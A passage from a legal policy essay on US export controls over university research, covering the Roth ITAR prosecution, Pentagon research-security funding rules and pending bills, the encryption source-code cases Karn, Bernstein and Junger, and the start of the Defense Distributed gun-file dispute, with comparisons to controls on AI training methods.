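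The university joined the second phase through a subcontract that Roth helped to write. According to the Sixth Circuit's appeal opinion, *United States v. Roth* (2011), the subcontract acknowledged that the work was subject to export controls and incorporated federal regulations that barred foreign nationals from the project. The Air Force had also marked several of the required reports as export controlled. The *Government's Trial Brief*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, adds that a clause on "Export-Controlled Data Restrictions" appeared directly above the signatures, including Roth's.

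Roth nevertheless proposed two research assistants, an American named Truman Bonds and a Chinese citizen named Xin Dai. Sherman objected to Dai, so they split the work, with Bonds handling the controlled data at the company and Dai working at the university without it. A few months later, in about July 2005, the company, with Roth's consent, told Bonds to start sending Dai his weekly reports. That autumn the company installed the Force Stand in the university laboratory, where Dai used it routinely. The instrument had been built for the project to measure the force an actuator produces. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, saw it on a laboratory tour during Roth's plasma seminar, and somebody explained to him how it worked. Prosecutors charged that tour as a separate count.

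When Dai was about to graduate in 2006, Roth wanted Nourgostar to replace him. The company refused. Roth then asked the university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, to seek a licence, arguing that although the project was military, its subject was already in the public domain. Witherspoon concluded that the data were controlled and warned Roth not to take any project material on an upcoming lecture trip to China. The company's managers also warned him not to disclose the research there.

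Roth took a printed weekly report, a flash drive with more project files, and a laptop to China. The laptop held a proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which included export-controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files in China. But while he was there, Roth had Dai email him a draft paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account. When customs officers inspected Roth on his return through Detroit, he was carrying the weekly report and a printout of Witherspoon's warning.

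The draft paper, which Roth and Dai wrote together, is the part of the case closest to ordinary academic life. Roth later considered submitting it for publication. The dean of engineering told him he would need the university's approval to present Dai's results. Roth never got that approval, but he emailed the paper to Nourgostar anyway in 2007.

### What the courts decided

The jury found Roth guilty of one count of conspiracy, fifteen of unlicensed export and one of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced*.

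On appeal, Roth argued that his data were not military because the second phase involved tests on a civilian aircraft and he had left before anyone fitted an actuator to any aircraft. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument because the ITAR cover information required to design and develop a weapon. The controls therefore apply at every stage of a project whose final goal is a military drone.

Roth also argued that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of controlled weapons and related data. The court held that the government only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. This standard still protects honest mistakes, and the trial judge had told the jury not to convict Roth if he believed in good faith that his conduct was lawful. Roth had trouble using that defence because many people had warned him.

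Roth's last argument was that he had never opened the DARPA proposal. The court found enough evidence that he knew what was in it, since he had discussed the Boeing information with Sherman and knew it was controlled. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Export Law Blog's *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal* (2011) reported.

Roth did not argue on appeal that the project was fundamental research, and the Sixth Circuit did not rule on it, so the case is weak authority on the exact limits of the exemption. The argument would probably have failed, though. Under the ITAR, university research is not fundamental if the researchers accept restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work and applies specific controls on who may see the results. Roth's contract restricted who could see the results. The new measurements were therefore not public, although his earlier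 physics paper still was.

### Contract terms to look for

The EAR treat some of the same terms more leniently, so a lawyer needs to know which regulations apply before reading the contract.

| Term in the contract | Results under the EAR | Results under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| A private sponsor can refuse publication | Not excluded | Not exempt |
| The government can refuse publication | Excluded if the researchers comply and the government clears them | Not exempt until the government approves release |
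| The government limits foreign participation | Excluded if the researchers comply and are free to publish | Normally not exempt |
| The sponsor supplies secret technology | Can be excluded, but the supplied technology is not | Can be exempt, but the supplied technology is not |
| The contract only mentions that export laws exist | No effect | No effect |

The more lenient EAR rule would not have protected Roth even if his drones had been civilian, because it covers only researchers who obey the government's restrictions, and he had put a Chinese citizen on a project that barred foreign nationals.

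It is less clear whether a private company's ban on foreign team members disqualifies research from the fundamental-research exclusion, but university contract offices commonly treat it as disqualifying. They also worry about side agreements, because if a professor privately promises a sponsor not to publish something, the researchers have accepted a restriction, even if the university's own contract guarantees the right to publish.

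### Working with a company's unreleased model

Suppose an AI company lends a university group the weights and training code of an unreleased model so the group can study how it works. One of the group's doctoral students is a Chinese citizen.

The weights and code are secret, so they are subject to the EAR even if everything the group discovers is fundamental research. They are EAR99 today, so the student can generally use them without a licence. But the group would need a licence to send them to a colleague at Beihang University in Beijing, because the university is on the Entity List.

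The company can check the group's draft for secret code without affecting the exclusion. But if the group finds that the model deceives its users, and the contract lets the company block the paper to avoid embarrassment, the group is not free to publish and its findings are subject to the EAR. AI companies have obvious reasons to want such a veto, so a university should check the contract for one before accepting the model.

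The group may also fine-tune the model by training it further on the group's own data. The new weights would reveal a great deal about the company's original weights. The company could keep the new weights secret but let the group publish its method and results, which would split the project into a controlled part and an excluded part.

The company can more simply keep the weights and let the group send questions to the model over the internet. Because the group never receives the weights or code, the company does not release them to the student. This works for testing a model's behaviour, but not for research that requires access to its internal calculations.

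A military version of the project would be much riskier. If the Air Force paid the group to adapt a vision model for an armed drone, the ITAR could apply. Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, testing the model on civilian photographs first would not keep the early work outside the regulations.

### Limiting collaboration through grants

Section 734.8 does not entitle researchers to federal money, and the government has increasingly used grants to discourage collaborations that the EAR permit.

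In January 2021, the first Trump administration issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which set a policy of protecting federally funded research from misappropriation while keeping it open. According to Mayer Brown, the Biden administration agreed with the premise and told agencies to collect more information from universities and require them to run research security programmes. The memorandum remains in use, and the Pentagon cites it as a basis for its 2026 rules.

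Those rules came in a January 7, 2026 memorandum from Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering at the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War. In *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW-Funded Research*, the department announced a shared database of risk reviews, more spot checks of grants, and plans for automated vetting and continuous monitoring where practicable.

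A decision matrix that the Department of War (2026) wrote for officials who review grant proposals bars Pentagon funding for university research that involves collaboration with, or equipment from, any organisation on any of 13 government lists, including the Entity List. Congress had enacted a much narrower ban in Section 215 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. That section covers collaboration with institutions on just one of the lists, the Section 1286 list, and lets the Pentagon waive the ban for individual grants.

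The Section 1286 list names foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a threat to the research it funds. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* includes many military academies, as well as large civilian universities such as Shanghai Jiao Tong, Moscow State and Sharif in Tehran. It also includes Fudan University, where Roth lectured in 2006. He also lectured at Tsinghua, which is not listed as a whole, but one of its policy centres is.

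The EAR allow an American professor with a Pentagon grant for AI research to share fundamental research with a colleague at Shanghai Jiao Tong without a licence, but the Pentagon will not fund a proposal that includes the colleague. If the two have written a paper together in the past five years, officials must require some measure to reduce the risk, though under the matrix, co-authorship alone is not grounds for refusing the grant. The rule limits their collaboration, but the colleague can still download the finished paper like anyone else.

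The Department of War then ordered 30 universities to audit their existing foreign collaborations and report by August 31, 2026, to remain eligible for federal research funding. All 30 complied, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, which reprints the department's October announcement. The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions".

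Some of those actions were precautionary and involved organisations not on the Section 1286 list. In its press release, the Select Committee on the CCP described the actions more strongly, as the termination of more than 80 collaborations with "Chinese entities of concern" (*Moolenaar*, 2026). The Pentagon's wording suggests that universities also cut ties the list did not require them to cut, which is understandable when they risk losing much larger grants.

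### Bills that would go further

Two bills from September 2025, both named the *Protecting American Research and Talent Act* (H.R. 5253 in the House and S. 2755 in the Senate), would extend the funding ban to every federal agency. The Senate text defines banned partners to include any Chinese university in the "Double First-Class" programme, which covers most of the country's leading universities, and any foreign person who holds a degree from a university in the programme.

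Read literally, the bill could bar a federal grant because one of the project's researchers is a Chinese citizen who studied at Tsinghua as an undergraduate. The Pentagon's matrix is much narrower and does not count having studied at a listed university as an affiliation. The bill allows waivers, but only for universities where international students make up less than 15 percent of enrolment and students from countries of concern make up less than 5 percent of those international students. Many major research universities would not qualify.

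The House bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to Policy Soup's bill-tracking page, *Protecting American Research and Talent Act*. The Senate bill was still in committee in June, according to WTFVote's page of the same name. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

Another proposal, a draft amendment to the 2026 defence bill, would have required universities to track certain researchers after they left and report any later work with designated foreign organisations to the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown, it would have applied to Pentagon-funded research "relating to an item subject to" dual-use export controls, and the researchers would have had their own reporting duties. If "subject to" had the same meaning as in the EAR, the amendment could have reached almost any AI project, since even an ordinary laboratory computer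 is subject to the EAR. Congress left the amendment out of the final act.

Congress also dropped the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal grants to researchers with broadly defined affiliations to "hostile foreign entities", as McKenzie reported in *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (2025). In May 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced a successor, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (SIRA Act). It would stop federal research money from supporting collaborations with people or organisations on government restricted lists. The law firm Choate warned in *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026) that the bill's definition of collaboration includes routine activities. Co-authorship and data sharing would count, according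 to *House Moves National Defense Administration Act Forward*, an update from NAICU, an association of private colleges.

Moolenaar offered the SIRA Act as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on the final bill in late November. The Senate's version would extend the Section 1286 funding limit and write the Pentagon's research security programme into law, according to Bill Sponsor's list of its provisions. The timing is important for Moolenaar because Democrats will control both chambers from January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes Republicans as rushing to advance their priorities before then.

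### The Select Committee's case

The Select Committee on the CCP has supplied much of the evidence for these restrictions. Its 2024 report, *CCP on the Quad*, counted about 8,800 papers with Pentagon funding and co-authors at Chinese institutions. More than 2,000 of them had co-authors in China's defence research and industrial base. The committee's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* reports that a second investigation, in 2025, found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025, over 700 of which involved defence-linked partners. In his January memorandum, Michael promised a damage assessment of selected cases the committee had raised.

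The committee's staff searched published papers for acknowledgements of Pentagon funding and co-authors at Chinese institutions, then checked those institutions for military ties. The defence-linked share rose from roughly a quarter in the first count to half in the second. The rise may reflect closer ties with Chinese military research, or a broader definition of "defence-linked". An acknowledgement does not show how much of the money went to the joint work, since authors often list every grant that supported any of them.

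These counts include only published papers, so they cannot show that anyone passed on secret or controlled technology. The committee's best argument does not require proof of that. An American company needs a licence to send Beihang University an ordinary laboratory instrument, yet the EAR let an American professor spend two years doing fundamental research with Beihang's scientists. The Chinese team learns which experiments failed and how the Americans solve problems, much of which never appears in a paper. Even if the government should allow such work, it is reasonable to ask why the Pentagon should pay for it.

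In February 2026, the committee took up the case of a Stanford professor who held a post at a Chinese high-pressure physics centre. The centre belongs to China's nuclear weapons complex and is on the Entity List. According to committee figures reported by Mayer Brown, the professor had co-authored about 58 papers that acknowledged US Energy Department support, 31 of them with the centre.

The committee also doubts that universities can police themselves. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* says that in some cases the committee's investigators found efforts to obscure foreign relationships. In October 2026 the committee released more than 700 pages of records from the National Science Foundation's inspector general. According to the Tribune's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act*, the records describe undisclosed foreign appointments, payments from Chinese institutions and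 repeated failures to tell funding agencies about them. These cases are serious, but they mainly support stricter enforcement of disclosure rules, because hiding a second salary already breaks existing rules and openly writing a paper with a Chinese colleague usually does not.

### The universities' reply

The universities have not opposed every restriction. In a letter on the 2026 defence bill, the Association of American Universities (AAU) supported extending the funding limit based on the Section 1286 list. A university can check that list to see whether the limit applies to a foreign partner.

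University associations object to bans with vague or very broad definitions. The AAU and the APLU, which represents public and land-grant universities, asked Congress to remove the SAFE Research Act because it would "set back the nation's research enterprise". They said its "enormously broad definitions" would in practice force universities to end work with many foreign institutions if they wanted federal funding, according to the American Institute of Physics.

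University associations have an interest in the outcome, but independent evidence also suggests that cutting ties harms research. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (2022), by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and colleagues, compares American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating scientists' Chinese ties in 2018, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when the researchers took citations into account. The study concerned biomedical science and investigations of individuals, so a funding ban's effect on AI research could be larger or smaller.

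ResNet, an image-recognition network, is an example of what Americans have gained from Chinese scientists in AI research. Four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published it in 2015. It made very deep networks practical by adding each block's input back to its output. Transformers use the same technique, so today's leading American language models depend on it. Two of the four researchers were doctoral students at the University of Science and Technology of China and Xi'an Jiaotong University, both now on the Section 1286 list. Microsoft paid for the work, so the Pentagon's rules would not have stopped it, but a similar partnership with a university group would now be ineligible for Pentagon funding.

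One success like this does not show that collaboration with a weapons institute is worthwhile. The Pentagon can refuse to fund such work without losing much, particularly if it keeps the list accurate and grants waivers when the science justifies them. The case for the degree rule in S. 2755 is much weaker. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) found that about 90 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were still living in the United States in 2017. Denying grants to projects that include such people would push some of them to take their skills to China.

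## Encryption source code: published software that stayed under control

Publishing an encryption program has not always taken it outside the EAR, as publishing a training method does. For much of the 1990s, an American who posted a strong encryption program on the internet without a licence risked prosecution, even if bookshops were already selling the same code in print. Developers no longer need a licence to publish such code, but section 734.7(b) still treats it differently from most other published software.

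Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies depend on reading foreign communications, and officials feared that strong encryption would stop them from doing so. Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled most encryption software under the ITAR, alongside weapons.

### Karn's book and diskette

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, asked the State Department whether it controlled exports of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Part Five printed source code for several encryption algorithms. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the code from Part Five, and the department classified it as a munition.

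The ITAR exempted information in the public domain, and Karn argued that this covered the diskette too. In a letter rejecting his appeal, the U.S. Department of State (1995) said that the exemption applied only to "technical data", meaning know-how about items on the Munitions List. Encryption software was itself on the list. The department wrote that it controlled the diskette because the software "can function to encrypt communications", regardless of any information it might also contain.

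The book and the diskette differed less than this suggests, because the diskette held text files that a user had to compile (translate into a form the machine can run) before encrypting anything. A reader of the book could type in or scan the same code and then compile it, though Karn admitted that this took more time and effort.

Karn sued and lost. Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's decision to put an item on the Munitions List. Karn could still bring constitutional claims, and the judge assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected the code. He then applied the O'Brien test, from a 1968 Supreme Court case about burning draft cards, which lets the government restrict expression to pursue an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, if it restricts no more than it needs to. Richey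 decided that limiting the spread of encryption products met the test, and that the extra work of using the book was a rational reason to treat the book differently.

Karn's best practical argument was that the control achieved nothing. He pointed out in his *amended complaint* that foreign internet sites already offered working versions of several of the same algorithms. Richey refused to weigh this because he considered the danger of exporting encryption a foreign-policy judgement for the President. He added that without the controls, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from. In 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court because the rules had changed while the appeal was pending.

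Others used the exemption for printed matter to get software out of the country. Prosecutors had investigated Philip Zimmermann for several years after PGP, his program for encrypting email, spread over the internet. In 1997 his company printed the source code of a new version as a set of books and exported them legally. Volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program. The government had anticipated this and reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

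### The Justice Department's own doubts

Government lawyers had questioned these controls long before Karn did. In 1978 President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, about the ITAR's restrictions on cryptography. *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* concluded that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional because it was a prior restraint, which stopped people from speaking until an official gave permission, and lacked meaningful safeguards. According to a 1984 memorandum from the office, the opinion concerned ideas that scientists and mathematicians had developed without government supervision or support, as is true of most AI research at private companies.

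The State Department then revised its rules, and the Office of Legal Counsel reviewed the revision in July 1981. According to a later opinion summarising that review, the office divided the transfers of information covered by the rules into three categories and analysed each separately. The government's case for requiring a licence was strongest for exporters who had arranged to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use a technology, and weakest for people who had no such arrangement and only had reason to know that what they said might travel abroad. That last group includes academics who publish papers.

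The same question arose for civilian export controls. In *S. 979, Amendments to the Export Administration Act*, Olson (1984) reviewed a Senate bill that would have expressly put technology exports under the Act's licensing requirements. Theodore Olson, who headed the office, had also signed the 1981 opinion.

These opinions carry weight inside the government but do not bind courts. When Karn relied on three of them, the State Department replied that they were irrelevant because they dealt with technical data and his diskette contained software. This argument let the department keep requiring licenses for code without having to defend requiring them for ideas.

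President Clinton kept that reasoning when he moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996, and it is still in the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items* (section 742.15) bases the controls on software's "functional capacity to encrypt information", not on its informational or theoretical value.

### Bernstein: a win that the court withdrew

Daniel Bernstein's case tested whether ideas can be separated from functions. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and two C programs, and later wrote English instructions that translated the code almost line by line. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. After he sued, it said that the paper had not needed a licence but that the code and the English instructions did.

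Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest a legal distinction he thought was absurd. The ITAR controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short string from which nobody can feasibly work out the original. Bernstein showed how to build an encryption program around such a function. His source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

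By the time the case reached the Ninth Circuit, the Commerce Department regulated encryption exports. Its rules let people publish most software freely but denied that exemption to encryption code in electronic form. Posting the code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export. Officials reviewed each license application for whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a denial in court.

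In May 1999 a three-judge panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to express ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could do. Judge Fletcher rejected the idea that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove constitutional protection, noting that computers would soon respond to spoken commands too. The rules' limitation to exports did not matter either, because Bernstein had a right to speak to foreigners as well as Americans.

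The rules failed mainly because of their procedure. The Supreme Court's 1965 decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* requires a government that licenses speech to decide quickly and allow prompt court review. The Commerce rules provided for neither and gave officials almost unlimited discretion. Courts can also uphold a prior restraint when publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country, but the government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would do so.

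Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to teach and discuss ideas, but argued that most people who export encryption code want to give somebody a working tool. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to his own work, but would not have struck them down for everyone. Judge Bright joined the majority but saw merit in Nelson's view of how code functions, and suggested the Supreme Court might take the case.

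Even this victory was limited. Fletcher wrote that much software is not expressive, and she took no position on object code. A licensing system with clear criteria, short deadlines and court review might have satisfied the panel.

On September 30, 1999, Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew the opinion and ordered a larger panel to rehear the appeal. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court. The trial judge dismissed it in 2003, after government lawyers indicated they did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's research. The withdrawn opinion is not a precedent, though it is still worth reading for its arguments.

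### Junger: code is speech, but perhaps speech that needs a licence

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to put some encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify five programs, and it decided that four were on the control list. It also decided that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if the text contained listed software. The trial court ruled against him, reasoning that encryption code was too functional for the First Amendment to protect.

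The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000. Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court considers what the code can do later, when it weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would materially reduce it, a more demanding test than Richey was willing to apply in Karn's case.

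The Sixth Circuit did not carry out that inquiry. It accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, found that the record did not settle the matter, and told the trial court to consider whether Junger could still challenge the newly amended rules. *Junger* is binding authority in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee that source code is protected speech, but it does not establish that the government needs more than a good reason to require a license to export source code.

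### What remains undecided

No Supreme Court ruling settles whether export licensing of code is a prior restraint. The answer depends largely on whether a court thinks the government is licensing speech or the export of a tool that happens to be written as text. If it is speech, Fletcher's approach applies, and officials need either strict deadlines and court review or proof of an immediate catastrophe. If it is a tool, Richey's approach applies, and the government will usually win. In 2001 the Second Circuit combined elements of both in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a copyright case about a program for unlocking DVDs. The court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the program did.

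BIS still uses some of the procedures that troubled the Ninth Circuit. It decides encryption licence applications case by case, asking whether the export is consistent with national security and foreign policy interests. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts BIS's decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, although people can still bring constitutional claims. If BIS used the same procedure to license the publication of AI source code, a court that agreed with Fletcher would probably find the same faults.

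### The rule that survives

The government stopped requiring individual licences for public source code in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control* explained that the change was partly meant to take account of the open-source approach to software. Developers could post code under a licence exception if they told the government where it was, but the code remained subject to the EAR. BIS moved the provision in 2016, and since then public code that meets the conditions has been outside the EAR.

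Until March 29, 2021, every project that published listed encryption code had to send this notice, even if it used a textbook algorithm. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), then limited the requirement to "non-standard cryptography". The agency expected this change to reduce notices about public encryption software by 80 percent. The rule also dropped a similar notice requirement for most test versions of encryption programs.

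Section 734.7(b) now starts from the position that published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, and section 742.15(b) provides the way out. A developer who wants to release a program goes through these steps:

1. Check whether the program falls under 5D002, the control list's entry for encryption software. If it does not, the ordinary rule on publication applies.
2. Publish the source code in the ordinary sense of section 734.7(a). The developer can still charge royalties on commercial products that other people build with it.
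3. Decide whether the cryptography is standard. If it is, the code is outside the EAR and the developer does not have to tell anyone.
4. If the cryptography is non-standard, email BIS and an encryption coordinator at the National Security Agency. The email must give the code's internet address or include a copy.
5. Send another email if the address changes. A developer who sent a copy must send a new one whenever the cryptographic functions change, but a developer who gave an address does not have to report updates posted there.

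The government does not approve or reject the notice. Section 742.15(b) sets no deadline for it, but BIS's older guidance, *Notification Requirements for "Publicly Available" Encryption Source Code*, told developers to send it before exporting. That is still sensible, because non-standard code does not qualify for release until the developer has emailed the notice. Under section 734.17, putting controlled encryption code on an open website counts as an export, so a developer who forgets to send the notice may have exported a listed item worldwide.

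Most projects can stop at the third step. Sivakumar's *Publication is not a Panacea* gives TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections, as an example of standard cryptography. The EAR define cryptography as non-standard if it uses proprietary or unpublished methods, including algorithms that no recognised standards body has adopted and that have not otherwise been published. A new algorithm that has already appeared in a journal therefore does not count as non-standard.

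It is unclear how the definition applies to a developer who first reveals a new algorithm by posting its source code. If the post itself counted as publishing the algorithm, no notice would be necessary, but the notice requirement would then cover almost nothing, since it applies only to public code. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* treats the email as a condition for releasing non-standard code, and sending one is much easier than going through a legal dispute.

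If the source code qualifies, the matching compiled program is outside the EAR too. If a company gives away a compiled program but keeps the source secret, the program remains controlled as long as it is classified under 5D002, though mass-market products can leave that classification by a separate route. Section 734.7(b) covers only software, so the ordinary publication rule applies to a paper that explains an encryption method.

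Karn's distinction also survives in a note to section 734.3, which treats a printed book of encryption code as outside the EAR but the same code on a diskette or CD-ROM as subject to them. For public code, section 742.15(b) has removed nearly all the practical difference. (Files for making guns are the other exception to the publication rule, and there the format still matters a great deal.)

These rules will rarely affect an AI laboratory. Ordinary training code does not fall under 5D002, and a program that uses a standard library to encrypt its connections does not need a notice. The most likely exception is research on computing with encrypted data, where a team might invent a new form of cryptography that lets a model process encrypted medical records without decrypting them. If the team releases the code before describing the method anywhere else, it should send the email.

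### Why the controls failed, and how far AI is similar

The lawsuits were only one of several pressures that led the government to loosen encryption controls. The White House announced the change in September 1999, four months after Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit and two weeks before the court withdrew that decision. By then the software industry had been lobbying for it for years.

The foreign supply of encryption was part of the problem. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Some of the best cryptographers were also foreign. In 2000 the US government chose a design by two Belgians as its new encryption standard.

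The availability of foreign substitutes is a weaker objection to controlling AI methods than it was to controlling encryption. As with encryption, a control on published American methods would leave foreigners with good alternatives, including Chinese training methods such as GRPO and Huawei's and Baidu's own software frameworks for building models. But a foreign encryption program only had to be strong enough to resist an eavesdropper, while a better training method is still valuable to a company that already has a decent one.

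American companies also needed to export encryption, which banks, online shops and web browsers required to work safely. Until the late 1990s, most could export only weakened versions with short keys, commonly of 40 bits. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, used a network of computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Such weak encryption gave foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Even after the 2000 reform, *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products* (2008), a law firm article on FindLaw, argued that the remaining reviews put American software companies at a significant disadvantage.

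This pressure would be weaker for secret AI methods, because a company can sell a model's answers worldwide without telling customers how it trained the model. Companies would mainly object that their foreign researchers might need deemed-export licences. Controls on open code would meet much more resistance, because companies around the world build products on shared AI software and help maintain it.

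Encryption code and AI training methods are about equally easy to copy. Snuffle took up less than four pages, and the core of the Muon optimiser is a few dozen lines of code. Once either is online, the government cannot withdraw it from circulation. But anyone with a home computer could use an encryption program at full strength, while a company needs thousands of advanced chips to get the full benefit of a new method for training large models. The United States can restrict those chips even if everyone has the method, whereas it never had a comparable way to limit the use of encryption.

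The public may also react differently to controls on AI. Strong encryption protected Americans from criminals and surveillance, and Fletcher emphasized that the case affected everyone's privacy. Ordinary people would have less reason to feel personally threatened by a licence requirement for AI training code, although researchers and open-source developers would object.

The legal arguments about encryption apply best to AI papers and source code. AI researchers, like cryptographers, use both to explain methods and check each other's work, and the Justice Department's 1978 reasoning would apply directly to a rule that made private scientists get permission to publish. The government could reply that training code, like encryption code, performs a function, but that argument would be harder to make about a paper. Whether model weights count as speech is a separate question, since people cannot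 read them as they read source code.

Encryption controls did keep strong encryption out of many exported products for years, which presumably helped American intelligence agencies. They also left lasting security weaknesses. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported the old export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

Each month of a similar delay could matter more in AI. Good encryption algorithms last for decades, so foreigners who got one late still had the full benefit afterwards. AI training methods improve so quickly that a rival who gets one a year late may find it already out of date. But a control can only produce that delay if it applies before the method is public, which is when Bernstein's objections to licensing are strongest.

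## Gun files: control that depends on the file format

Section 734.7(c), the other exception to the publication rule, applies to computer files that let a machine make a gun. BIS added it in 2020, seven years after the State Department told a Texas organisation to take its plans for a plastic pistol off the internet. Whether the exception covers a posted file depends mostly on how much work it would take to turn the file into a finished weapon.

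### The Liberator

Defense Distributed, which campaigns for access to guns, began posting free gun design files in 2012. The best known were for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers, while a computer-controlled milling machine cuts one from a solid block, and both follow instructions in a file. Guns made this way need not carry a serial number, so police have trouble tracing them. Americans could legally make such guns for their own use, so the federal dispute was about foreigners' access to the files.

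On May 8, 2013, the State Department asked Defense Distributed to remove the files, which people had already downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. The department argued that the files potentially contained technical data about weapons on the Munitions List, that posting such data where foreigners could download it was an export, and that an exporter needed approval first (Davis 2016, *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*).

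Defense Distributed took the files down and asked which of them the ITAR covered. The regulations set a target of 45 days for an answer, but the department took nearly two years. It decided that the ITAR covered six of the original files, according to Lawfare. Defense Distributed also sold a desktop milling machine, the Ghost Gunner. The department restricted exports of the files the machine used to cut a lower receiver, the part of an AR-15 rifle that federal law treats as the firearm, but not exports of the machine or its manual.

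### Permission to make data public

The ITAR exempt information in the public domain, which would seem to include anything on a website that anyone can read. The department answered that the exemption covers only data that are already public, and that anyone who wants to make weapons data public must get permission first. Otherwise a person could remove a missile design from control by posting it.

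Defense Distributed sued in 2015. That June, the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed writing the permission requirement into the ITAR. An author would need approval from the State Department, the Pentagon's security review office or another official with the authority to release technical data before publishing it in a journal, at a conference or online. Data posted without approval would stay controlled. People who passed it on would break the rules only if they knew the release was unapproved, but the government could notify them that it was. The requirement would not cover fundamental research, principles commonly taught in schools or the contents of patents.

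The department described the requirement as "not new", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier testimony. In Bernstein's encryption case, the head of its export control office told the court that the department did not use the ITAR to make people submit scientific information for review before general publication.

The department never finished this part of the proposal, which would have settled the argument. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2016) adopted other definitions but put off the one for the public domain, along with a paragraph that would have named internet posting as a form of export. The department promised separate rules on both and said the existing controls would stay in place in the meantime. The theory therefore survived, and cautious lawyers still follow it. Sivakumar, for example, advises that weapons data count as public only if they are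 released by a route listed in the ITAR or with the department's explicit authorisation.

Under the EAR, by contrast, most unclassified technology stops being controlled once its owner posts it online. Moving a gun from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's would therefore end controls on any files about it that people posted, unless BIS wrote an exception.

### From the Fifth Circuit to the settlement

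Defense Distributed asked for a preliminary injunction that would have let it post files while its lawsuit continued. The Fifth Circuit refused in September 2016 by two votes to one, without deciding whether the files were speech or whether posting them was an export. Judge Davis, writing for the majority, compared the harm from each possible mistake. Wrongly refusing the injunction would suspend Defense Distributed's rights temporarily, while wrongly granting it would let the company release new files, which foreign websites would copy and keep online indefinitely. That reasoning will help the government in almost any case about files that can't be withdrawn once posted, even if the government's legal theory is weak.

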